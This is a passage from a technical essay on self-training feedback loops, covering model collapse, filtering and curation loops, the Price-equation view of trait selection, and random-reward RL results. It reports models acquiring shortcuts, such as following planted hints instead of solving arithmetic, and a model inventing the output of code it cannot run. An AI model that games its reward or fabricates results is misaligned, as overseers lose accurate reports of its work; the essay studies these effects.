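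The experiment used one small model, short answers and LoRA. The distinction between temperature and discrimination was also based on the results, not predicted in advance. Only one run in three supported the original hypothesis that calibration would fail in an earlier round than accuracy. Still, the experiment removed the suspected causes and the effect disappeared, which is rare in studies of self-training.

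### Decoding that exaggerates the majority

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) showed that how a model picks its outputs can amplify a bias. For example, a set of photos might show female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses. This is the most accurate policy available, right 67% of the time, but if people post the labelled photos online and the next classifier trains on them, doctors start to disappear from the data. A classifier that randomly labels two-thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" is right only 56% of the time, but it preserves the proportions.

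Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure *consistently calibrated* if the bias of a model's outputs stays within some small δ of the bias of its training data. They prove that if each round adds m examples from people and k from the latest model, the total amplification never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. The bound is easy to derive for a loop that has reached a steady state. If the model's excess bias is e, the data's excess is e × k/(m + k), because only the model's share carries it. The model adds at most δ to that, so in the worst case e = e × k/(m + k) + δ, and solving for e gives the bound. When 80% of new data comes from the model, the loop can multiply the one-round error by at most five. The error accumulates as a geometric series, as the delivery platform's bonus error did.

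In one of their experiments, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completed sentences for 13 rounds, and the model wrote 80% of each round's new data. Nobody rewarded quotation marks, but the average number per completion still rose from 0.4 to 0.6 under top-p sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 under *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. The increase under beam search exceeded their bound, which can happen because they estimated δ from the first model alone.

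The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% under top-p sampling and fell to about 11.5% under beam search. A developer who had introduced a toxicity filter at the same time would probably have attributed the drop to the filter.

Repeated training doesn't always make things worse. When Taori and Hashimoto trained for five times as many passes, the beam-search model ended up producing only 0.8 quotation marks per completion. It had memorised so much of its training data that even its most probable outputs reflected the data's variety, but by then it was also a very poor language model. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the model had only one self-written answer per question to memorise.

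### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Even exact sampling loses things in the end, because no sample is infinite. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, illustrate this with a normal distribution. Draw M numbers from it, estimate the mean and variance, draw M new numbers from the normal distribution with those estimates, and repeat. With the standard unbiased estimator, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor:

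σ²ₙ₊₁ = σ²ₙ · Sₙ, where Sₙ follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by M − 1.

The factor Sₙ averages exactly 1, so the expected variance stays at its original value. But each round multiplies the variance by Sₙ, which adds log Sₙ to its logarithm. The average of log Sₙ is negative, roughly −1/(M − 1), so over many rounds the logarithm of the variance tends to minus infinity and the variance tends to zero with probability 1.

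The same thing happens to someone who repeatedly bets all their savings on a coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 50% on tails. Each toss is fair on average, but one win and one loss turn 100 into 75. The average over all gamblers stays at 100 only because a few of them become very rich.

With M = 100, the variance in a typical run halves about every 70 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 1/25,000 of the original. The mean also drifts, and in a typical run it settles at the wrong value as the variance disappears. Larger samples slow the collapse. With a million samples per round, halving the variance takes about 700,000 rounds, so the proof that collapse is certain has very little bearing on a developer who runs five rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data would prevent collapse altogether. For the Gaussian, Shumailov and colleagues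 found that the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

Habits can disappear in the same way. Suppose each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in the M answers it trained on. A habit that appears in a share q of answers has an expected share of q in every later round. But if any batch contains no example of it, the habit is gone for good. For a habit found in one answer in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 answers misses it 37% of the time. Eventually only one habit is left, and each habit's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. So a habit in 4% of answers has a 4% chance of taking over and otherwise dies out. Population geneticists call this genetic drift. Real language models don't copy frequencies so literally, and they can still produce a phrase that the last batch lacked, which slows the loss.

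### The experiments that gave collapse its name

Shumailov and colleagues called the phenomenon *model collapse*, though the first version of their paper used the term "model dementia". In early collapse the model loses the rare parts of the distribution, and in late collapse the remaining distribution has little variety and barely resembles the original. Their second paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), appeared in *Nature* and made the idea famous. It lists three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training procedures.

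In the language-model experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The fine-tuned model then read each 64-token block of the original text and wrote the next 64 tokens, which became the next model's training data. The researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real text, and the score rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations of model-written data. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation made the damage minor. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a passable answer, but the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

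The experiment can't show that the theory explains this result, though the result looks like what the theory predicts. The theory describes what finite sampling loses when the sampling is exact. OPT-125m wrote its text by beam search, and the training made five passes over the data, so both of the departures from the theory's assumptions that Sumit and colleagues studied were present. The later generations also produced text that the original model would hardly ever have written, which accumulated training errors might explain but the loss of rare content doesn't.

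### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the loops described so far, except Taori and Hashimoto's, new text mostly replaces the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that on the internet, new text usually adds to the old. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a dataset of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on test stories rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Because the models trained on accumulated stories saw more data, the researchers also gave the replacement models equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

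A simple case shows why. Suppose that the task is to estimate an average, and that each batch of data adds an independent error with variance v. If every new model trains only on the newest batch, the estimate moves by one whole error per round, and after n rounds the expected squared error is nv. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch is just 1/i of the data. Its error enters the estimate divided by i, which contributes v/i² to the squared error. The total is

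v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < v · π²/6 ≈ 1.64v.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression. The next table gives the squared error in the averaging example as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 |
| A growing dataset, all of it from the newest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
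| The original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| A growing dataset of real data | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data prevents the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful. Training on the original batch alone would have kept the error at 1. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly objects that accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

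The result was also weaker for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photos of faces. With accumulation, test error still rose, though much more slowly than without it. The generated faces kept major differences, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

### What counts as collapse

Whether those face generators collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that people have turned a complicated set of results into an oversimplified threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) discusses several, including error that grows without limit, variance that shrinks to nothing, and the loss of particular kinds of content. If collapse means unlimited growth in error, accumulating data prevents it in the regression theory.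 The face generators collapsed at least partly under the definition based on lost content, because glasses disappeared from the faces they produced.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026), which studies several models training on one another's output, uses a stricter standard. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data. The accumulating loop in the table would count as collapsed, since its error after 100 rounds is 163 times that of real data.

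*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), among the more alarmed accounts, still describes collapse as inevitable when a model trains only on synthetic data, and as generally irreversible. Collapse is inevitable if each round's data replaces the previous data and the loop runs long enough, but it is irreversible only if no new real data ever arrives.

For attribution, the choice of measurement matters more than whether the result is called "collapse". Sumit and colleagues' model lost 60% of its entropy and almost none of its accuracy, so a reader given only the entropy figure would think the model had changed a lot, while a reader given only the accuracy figure would think it had barely changed.

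### When fresh data keep arriving

The web keeps gaining human text as well as synthetic text. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a training loop in which each round adds new data, a share α of it real, to everything collected before. They prove that if the same kind of model trained on n real examples has an error that shrinks like n⁻ᵖ, then after t rounds the contaminated model's error shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t⁻ᵖ and t⁻ᵅ (with an extra logarithmic factor if the two are equal).

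The exponent α comes from dilution. The newest batch makes up about 1/t of the pool. Its real data contains no inherited error, and its synthetic data has about as much as the rest of the pool. Each round therefore multiplies the inherited error by about 1 − α/t, and over many rounds the product of these factors is something like t⁻ᵅ.

The model recovers, but it can take a very long time. If p is 0.5 and at least half of the new data are real, the error bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% are real, the number of rounds must increase by a factor of 1,024 to halve the bound. If the supposedly real data are biased in a fixed way, the model converges to the biased distribution just as reliably.

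The theorem doesn't cover the usual way of training a language model, because cross-entropy, the standard training loss, doesn't meet its assumptions. The researchers also tested the idea on a 125-million-parameter GPT model, which they fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real data, the model's output lost almost all its variety. With 10% real data, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting real text. That improvement isn't evidence that the synthetic 90% helped, because each round also added real passages that the model had not yet trained on.

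### Larger models

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) investigated why some researchers report that models improve by training on their own text while others report collapse. They used the open OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, starting from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then trained on that text.

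Performance slipped. The smaller model's average on six benchmarks went from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a single round on the smaller model, keeping only text of low, middling or high perplexity didn't help either. As a control, the researchers trained the original models on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings. On the mixture that OLMo-2's developers use for the second stage of its training, the smaller model rose to 60.6 and the larger stayed at 65.3, so the settings alone don't explain the decline. (A control on the first-stage mixture raised the smaller model's average to 66.3, above the larger model's, which is hard to believe from so little extra training.)

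Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training. This seems to contradict the zero-gradient result, but they could both be true because training always adds some noise to the weights. A well-trained model sits near a point where most small changes make it worse, so even noise with no preferred direction can lower its scores. The experiments didn't vary how the models sampled or how often they trained on each text, so they don't rule out the causes that Sumit and colleagues found. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude that reported improvements probably come from the human design of the pipelines. This is plausible, but they didn't test any such pipeline.

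A training loop can pass only text from one generation to the next, restarting each time from the same base model, or it can pass on the weights as well. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, ran both versions for 50 generations on technical documents. They converted the outputs into vectors of 384 numbers and measured the volume the vectors filled on a logarithmic scale. The log volume fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Per dimension, the squared spread of the outputs shrank to about two-thirds of its original size in the first case and to about 2% in the second.

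The gap is striking, but there are two reasons for caution. Gu and colleagues' other measure, a conservative bound on the same volume, fell by 142 in the restarted loop and by only 2.4 in the loop that carried its weights over. They interpret this disagreement as a sign of early collapse that the cruder bound can't detect. More importantly, the last model in the carried-over loop had been fine-tuned 50 times, while the last model in the restarted loop had been fine-tuned only once. Fine-tuning a model for 50 rounds on a fixed set of synthetic text would show how much of the gap comes from the recursion and how much from the extra training.

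### What a developer has to rule out

A rare behaviour can vanish from a model, or a common one become stronger, even when no training signal favours the change. Suppose that a developer runs five rounds of training with a new reward, using 3,000 answers per round, and a certain phrase rises from 1% to 1.7% of answers. If each model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training batch, random sampling would give the phrase's rate a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points after five rounds, so chance alone could plausibly explain the rise of 0.7 points. Comparison with a frozen control model wouldn't reveal this drift, because the control is never retrained on sampled answers.

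The developer needs several runs of the loop with the reward and several without it, all with the same prompts, sampling settings, number of answers and number of passes. Random sampling will make the phrase more common in some runs and less common in others, so a rise in every run suggests a systematic cause. But truncation and repeated passes are also systematic causes, so the developer can attribute the rise to the reward only if the runs with it differ from the runs without it.

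In the goblin case, this reasoning slightly favours OpenAI's account. The word "goblin" was rare at first, and sharpening tends to make rare words rarer, so sharpening alone is unlikely to have started the rise. But once the reward had made the word a likely choice in some contexts, ordinary sharpening could have made it even more likely.

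## Rejection sampling and what a filter teaches beyond its test

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each problem, a test checks them, and developers fine-tune the model on the ones that pass. They then repeat the process with the new model. Unlike training on unfiltered outputs, this gives the model some outside information, namely which of its answers passed. But fine-tuning makes the model imitate everything in those answers, including features the test doesn't check.

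The idea comes from game-playing programs. In 2017 Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed *expert iteration* and tried it on the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves, a search program looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to imitate the search, which in turn improves the search. Zelikman and colleagues brought a similar cycle to language models in 2022 with STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", which used an answer key instead of a search. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the fine-tuned model reached 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is roughly 30 times larger.

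A filter like this provides no examples for questions the model always gets wrong. For these, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, then removed the answer from the prompt before training. So GPT-J learned partly from arguments it had worked out backwards from an answer it had been given.

Filtering by the answer key also keeps some bad reasoning. The common-sense questions had five options, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If half of a model's answers come from sound reasoning that is right 90% of the time, and the other half are guesses, about 18% of the kept answers are guesses.

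### How filtering changes the frequency of a feature

Let a(y) be the probability that the test accepts output y, and let A be the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. The kept outputs then follow the distribution

q(y) = π(y) · a(y) / A.

Let f(y) be 1 if an output has some feature, such as a checking step or the word "goblin", and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's frequency among the kept outputs is E[a·f]/A, where E is the average over the model's outputs before filtering. Subtracting the original frequency, E[f], gives

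change in frequency = (E[a·f] − A·E[f]) / A = Cov(a, f) / A.

If the new model reproduces the kept outputs exactly, a feature's frequency changes by its covariance with acceptance, divided by the mean acceptance rate. This change doesn't depend on why the feature and acceptance are correlated.

For example, suppose a feature appears in 40% of outputs, and the test accepts 60% of outputs with the feature and 30% of those without it. The average acceptance rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. The covariance between having the feature and being accepted is 0.24 − 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.072. Dividing this by the average acceptance rate gives about 0.17, so the feature rises from 40% of all outputs to 57% of accepted outputs.

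If the two acceptance rates stay the same, each round doubles the odds of the feature, and its frequency rises to 73% and then 84%. These numbers would be the same whether the feature is a checking step that catches errors or a stock phrase that the model writes whenever it uses a reliable method but that doesn't help the method work.

The later rounds do depend on how closely the feature is tied to what the test responds to. Suppose the test accepts 90% of outputs that use the reliable method and 10% of the rest, and the phrase appears in 62.5% of outputs that use the method and 25% of the others. The starting figures are the same as before, with the phrase in 40% of outputs and acceptance rates of 60% with it and 30% without it. But once nearly every output uses the method, the phrase levels off at about 62.5% of outputs.

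| Situation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates stay at 60% and 30% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| The phrase only loosely accompanies the method | 40% | 57% | 62% | 62% | 62.5% |
| The test always gives the same verdict on the same output | 40% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

In the last row, exact refitting leaves the model producing only outputs that pass, so further filtering changes nothing. Real fine-tuned models keep making new mistakes, so filtering still has some effect. All three situations look identical after one round. Results from more rounds can show how closely a feature is associated with success, but they still can't distinguish a feature that causes success from one that always occurs with such a cause.

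Rare features can become much more common before anyone notices. If a word appears in one output in 1,000 and doubles an output's chance of acceptance, the first round adds only one more mention per 1,000 outputs. If the word has the same effect on acceptance in every round, it appears in about half of all outputs after ten rounds.

### Easy problems and the features that come with them

The calculation so far treats the outputs as answers to a single prompt. With many prompts, the filter also changes the mix of problems, because easy problems produce more passing answers.

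Suppose that half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 10% pass rate. The model begins 60% of its answers to easy prompts and 20% of its answers to hard ones with a cheerful introduction, but within each group, answers with the introduction pass at the same rate as those without it. The introduction appears in 40% of all answers and 56% of the kept ones. A developer comparing these figures might conclude that the test favours cheerfulness.

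A model that learned the right distribution for each prompt would still use the cheerful introduction on 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, so its overall rate on the original mix of prompts would stay at 40%. But real models share weights across prompts, so training mostly on easy problems might make them use the introduction more often on all problems. Keeping the same number of answers per problem removes this confound, provided every problem has some passing answers.

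A developer who saved the rejected answers can use the covariance within each problem to predict, before training, how often the new model will show the feature. If the prediction is 57% and the new model shows the feature in 65% of its answers, exact refitting doesn't explain the remaining 8 points. They might come from repeated passes over the data, truncated sampling, leakage between prompts or chance. To find out whether the feature itself affects acceptance, the developer could delete it from some outputs, insert it into others and rerun the test.

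*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes an equivalent experiment on birds. In 1982, Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating. Because Andersson had changed only the tails, this was evidence that the tails themselves affected mating success.

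### The same covariance in reinforcement learning

The covariance formula is a version of the *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. In the notation of *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023), if w is fitness, z is a trait and bars denote averages, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄.

The first term measures selection, and the second measures how offspring differ from their parents. In rejection sampling, acceptance plays the role of fitness, and the second term is zero if the new model copies the kept outputs exactly. Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that the first term expresses only an association between trait and fitness. Soubki and colleagues use the example of Soviet breeders who selected foxes only for tameness but also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

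Reinforcement learning has the same structure. If output y earns reward r(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r · ∇log π] = Cov(r, ∇log π).

The last step works because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own outputs, which is also why the model learns nothing on average from unfiltered samples. Replacing r with the acceptance probability a gives Cov(a, ∇log π). The average gradient from fine-tuning on the kept answers is E[a · ∇log π]/A, which is the same covariance divided by the acceptance rate A. So, at the start of a round, rejection sampling moves the model in the same average direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The methods diverge once the model changes, because fine-tuning keeps using the old answers while reinforcement learning draws new ones.

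Let ω(y) be the ratio of an output's probability after an update to its probability before. Since ω averages 1 over the old model's outputs, the frequency of a feature f changes by exactly Cov(ω, f). For exact refitting to filtered outputs, ω = a/A, which gives the earlier formula. An idealised small step of reinforcement learning changes each output's probability by a fraction proportional to how far its reward is above or below the average, so ω ≈ 1 + η(r − r̄), where η is the step size. The feature's frequency then changes by about η · Cov(r, f).

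Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common in this way. They first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and the researchers assigned a trait that was correlated with quality but did not itself affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

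### A model that learns to follow hints

For a more realistic test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Except in a control version, each prompt included a hint saying that another person had suggested one of the four options. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. They ran each version three times.

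They then gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints, changed each hint to a different wrong option, and measured how much the answers followed the change. By the end of training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50% accurate hints, two of the three with 75%, and two of the three with 90%. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect was close to zero. This makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so only hints more accurate than that help a model that can't do the arithmetic. Without hints, the model learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

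The difference between runs matters for attribution because a developer who had done only one run with 90% accurate hints might or might not have found near-total dependence on hints, even with the same reward. The training method could help explain why a model gets stuck. Soubki and colleagues used a GRPO-style method, which samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a model always chooses the hinted option, all its answers to a question earn the same reward, so the comparison does not push the model to change.

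The hitchhiker analogy from biology fits this trait only loosely, though, because choosing the hinted option itself earns the reward when the hints are good. A filter or reward can spread both shortcuts and harmless traits that merely accompany success, and the covariance doesn't distinguish between them.

At the end of training, the sum of the covariances differed from the measured change in hint-following by less than 0.016, averaged over the three runs. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, through 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. They found these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret. Across individual updates, the covariance estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

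This agreement is expected, because the formula is an identity and must hold if the sampling is good enough. The researchers calculated ω by comparing the model's probabilities before and after each update, so they already had the updated model. ω reflects anything that changes those probabilities, including noise and leakage from other prompts. The result usefully shows that samples are enough to track a trait's growth, but it doesn't show that the reward caused that growth.

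Features correlated with the reward before training generally became stronger, and negatively correlated ones generally became weaker. These correlations could serve as an early warning, but they wouldn't have predicted how far the changes went, because the features levelled off after 3 to 5 updates while the model's accuracy kept improving.

*Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* gives the general reason. The covariance determines only the next step, and predicting the step after that requires knowing how the covariance will change. In the filtering example, the covariance started at 0.072 in all three situations. In the next round it was 0.073 in the first, 0.037 in the second and zero in the third.

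### Separating the pressures on a trait

A total covariance also does not show which part of the training produced it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers report verifying it experimentally across training pipelines and models. Apollo Research hopes that such measurements will help test the mostly qualitative arguments about the origins of misaligned traits and point to fixes for their root causes.

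The mathematics of covariance shows why a decomposition is possible at all. Suppose that a reward is the sum of a score for correctness, c, and a bonus for style, b. Then

Cov(c + b, f) = Cov(c, f) + Cov(b, f).

If a friendly greeting has a covariance of 0.02 with correctness and 0.06 with the bonus, three-quarters of the immediate increase in greetings comes from the bonus.

But removing the bonus might not remove three-quarters of the greetings that accumulate over a whole run. Without the bonus, the model would write different outputs, in which greetings might have a different covariance with correctness. Friendly answers might also be more accurate only because the bonus had already made the model write its best answers in a friendly style. This kind of decomposition describes the run that took place, so finding the total effect of the bonus still requires a run without it.

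### What repeated curation selects in the long run

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where a filtering loop ends up. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. The users' choices therefore filter the training data of any model that uses the dataset.

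In the theory, a person sees K outputs and picks output y with probability proportional to eʳ⁽ʸ⁾, where r(y) measures how much people like y. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs exactly. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by eʳ⁽ʸ⁾ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, an output's probability is proportional to its starting value times eᵗʳ⁽ʸ⁾.

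Repeated rounds therefore turn even a slight preference into a large one. Suppose that two styles start out equally common and one has a reward 0.1 higher, so a person choosing between one example of each would pick the higher-reward style 52.5% of the time. After 50 rounds, that style makes up more than 99% of outputs if K is large, and about 93% if K = 2, because the process is then about half as fast.

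Ferbach and colleagues also found that this loop is equivalent to a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the reward minus a penalty of β times the model's divergence from its starting point. For large K, t rounds of curation give the same result as training with β = 1/t. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty, even though no setting has changed.

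They proved that the average of eʳ rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(eʳ) / eʳ*,

where r* is the highest reward available at the start. This resembles the covariance identity with the reward itself as the trait, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Curation thus makes faster guaranteed progress when outputs vary more in quality, and it uses up that variation as it goes. If the starting model gives some probability to the top-reward outputs, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in the same proportions as in the starting model.

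In the filtering example, the loosely attached phrase settled at 62.5% because that was its original frequency among outputs that used the reliable method. The filter selected those outputs, but the phrase's frequency among them came from the original model. The loop also couldn't have produced top-reward outputs if the original model had never written any.

Adding data from the original source in every round limits the shift but doesn't prevent it. In the filtering example, with acceptance rates fixed at 60% and 30%, the feature settles at 56% instead of taking over if half of each round's training data is filtered and half comes from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that the average of eʳ stays above its starting value in such a mixture if the original outputs vary in reward. In their experiments with small photos, curation based on a classifier's confidence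 also amplified the classifier's biases.

### When two parties choose

Curation often involves people with different preferences. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which a company filters its model's outputs for training and the public then decides which of the released model's outputs to keep and share. Like Ferbach and colleagues, they assume that each party's preferences stay fixed and that the new model learns the filtered distribution exactly. They also assume that synthetic data eventually far outnumber the original data.

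If the company and the public have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear at an exponential rate. If their favourites only partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have no favourites in common, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the company decides which outputs survive and the public only chooses among those.

The company's advantage depends on how the loop works. In the idealised version, each new model learns the company's selection. Suppose instead that the public's selection supplied all the outputs for the company's next selection, and that both sides chose from large pools. Each round would then multiply an output's probability by e raised to the sum of the two rewards. The output with the highest total reward would come to dominate, even if it was neither side's favourite, regardless of who chose first.

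Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two sides have different sets of favourites, no loop of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Outputs that only the company ranks highest, and outputs that only the public ranks highest, both survive.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences wouldn't change the result.
- The result doesn't depend on the starting model, provided it could write everything.

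The summed version shows the trade-off. If one output has the highest total, the loop converges on it from any starting point and the others vanish. If the two sides' favourites tie for the highest total, both remain, in proportions set by the starting model. The theorem applies to loops that run forever with fixed preferences. A loop may never come close to the limit if the developer stops after a few rounds or users get bored with the favoured style.

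### When curation backfires

In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, curation always moves a model towards its users' preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that curation can fail to do this when models train on each other's outputs. They study two models that each learn from a mixture of real data, unfiltered synthetic data and curated synthetic data. Some of the synthetic data can come from the other model. For example, one model might write captions for images while the other generates images from captions.

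They prove that both models settle at a stable point if each round contains enough real data, then calculate how that point shifts when one model gets a larger share of curated data. The total effect combines that model's direct response with the changes that pass through the other model and come back. These two effects can reinforce each other or partly cancel. Under some conditions, they can leave the model that received the extra curated data less aligned with its own users' preferences than before.

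For example, users of the captioning model might prefer short captions, so curation would make its captions shorter. The image generator would train on those captions and start to draw vaguer pictures. The captioning model would then train on those pictures and get worse at describing detailed ones, which its users would dislike even more than long captions.

The proofs assume a loss function with a single minimum, which language models don't have, although Zhang and colleagues report the same kind of reversal in experiments without that assumption. So if approval falls after a company adds more curated data, the curators did not necessarily choose badly. A model can also change after somebody else curates a different one, even if its own filter and reward stay the same. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train one model while holding the other fixed, which it can't do if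 the other model belongs to a competitor.

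## Why random rewards can improve a model

Some language models have become much better at mathematics after training with rewards decided by coin tosses. According to the covariance formula, a reward makes a feature of the output more or less common only if the two are correlated. A coin toss isn't correlated with anything in the output, so to a first approximation no feature should change on average. Random rewards can't have taught the models any mathematics, so something else in the training must have helped, and it may also explain part of the improvement under ordinary rewards.

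### Rewards within a group

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each answer. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the experiments on random rewards use GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, the kind of method that Soubki and colleagues used in their hint experiment. Within a group of answers to the same question, answer i receives the *advantage*

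Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A positive advantage makes the whole answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### Gains from coin tosses and wrong answers

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

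| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | Matching the original model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 points |

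Rewards unrelated to correctness usually failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that train with very little supervision, and these too worked well on Qwen but rarely on the other families. Many researchers had tested new rewards mainly on Qwen models, so some may have credited their rewards with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

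As Qwen trained on random rewards, the share of its answers that included Python code in the reasoning rose from 65% to 95.6%. Qwen could not run the code, so it also made up the output. Before this training, it got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28% of the rest. If answers with code had stayed as accurate, their larger share would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

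Shao and colleagues then directly changed the model's habit of using code in its answers. Making the original model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. When they withheld the format reward from answers containing code, that reward stopped helping. But the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that less repetition may also have helped.

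### The random reward as a placebo

A random reward is similar to a placebo in a drug trial, where the placebo group gets the same appointments and the same kind of pill, but without the drug. The model still sees the questions, writes answers and updates its weights, but the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

The other odd rewards in the table contain some useful signal. Shao and colleagues point out that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them can reinforce mostly sound reasoning. The model has to follow an instruction to earn the format reward.

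*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with random rewards gives the model no information from the answer key. Two runs with the same random rewards and other random choices, but different answer keys, end with the same model because neither key affects any step. This holds only if nobody uses the key to choose the training questions or decide when to stop.

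A random reward changes a model's weights at almost every training step. These changes average out to zero, but they can still shift the model's average behaviour. Suppose a model uses a good method 20% of the time, and a random update raises or lowers the log-odds of using it by 1 with equal probability. The method's frequency becomes either 40% or 8%, which averages 24%. If the model starts at 80%, the same calculation gives an average of 76%, so the shift is not guaranteed to be an improvement.

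### Memorised test questions

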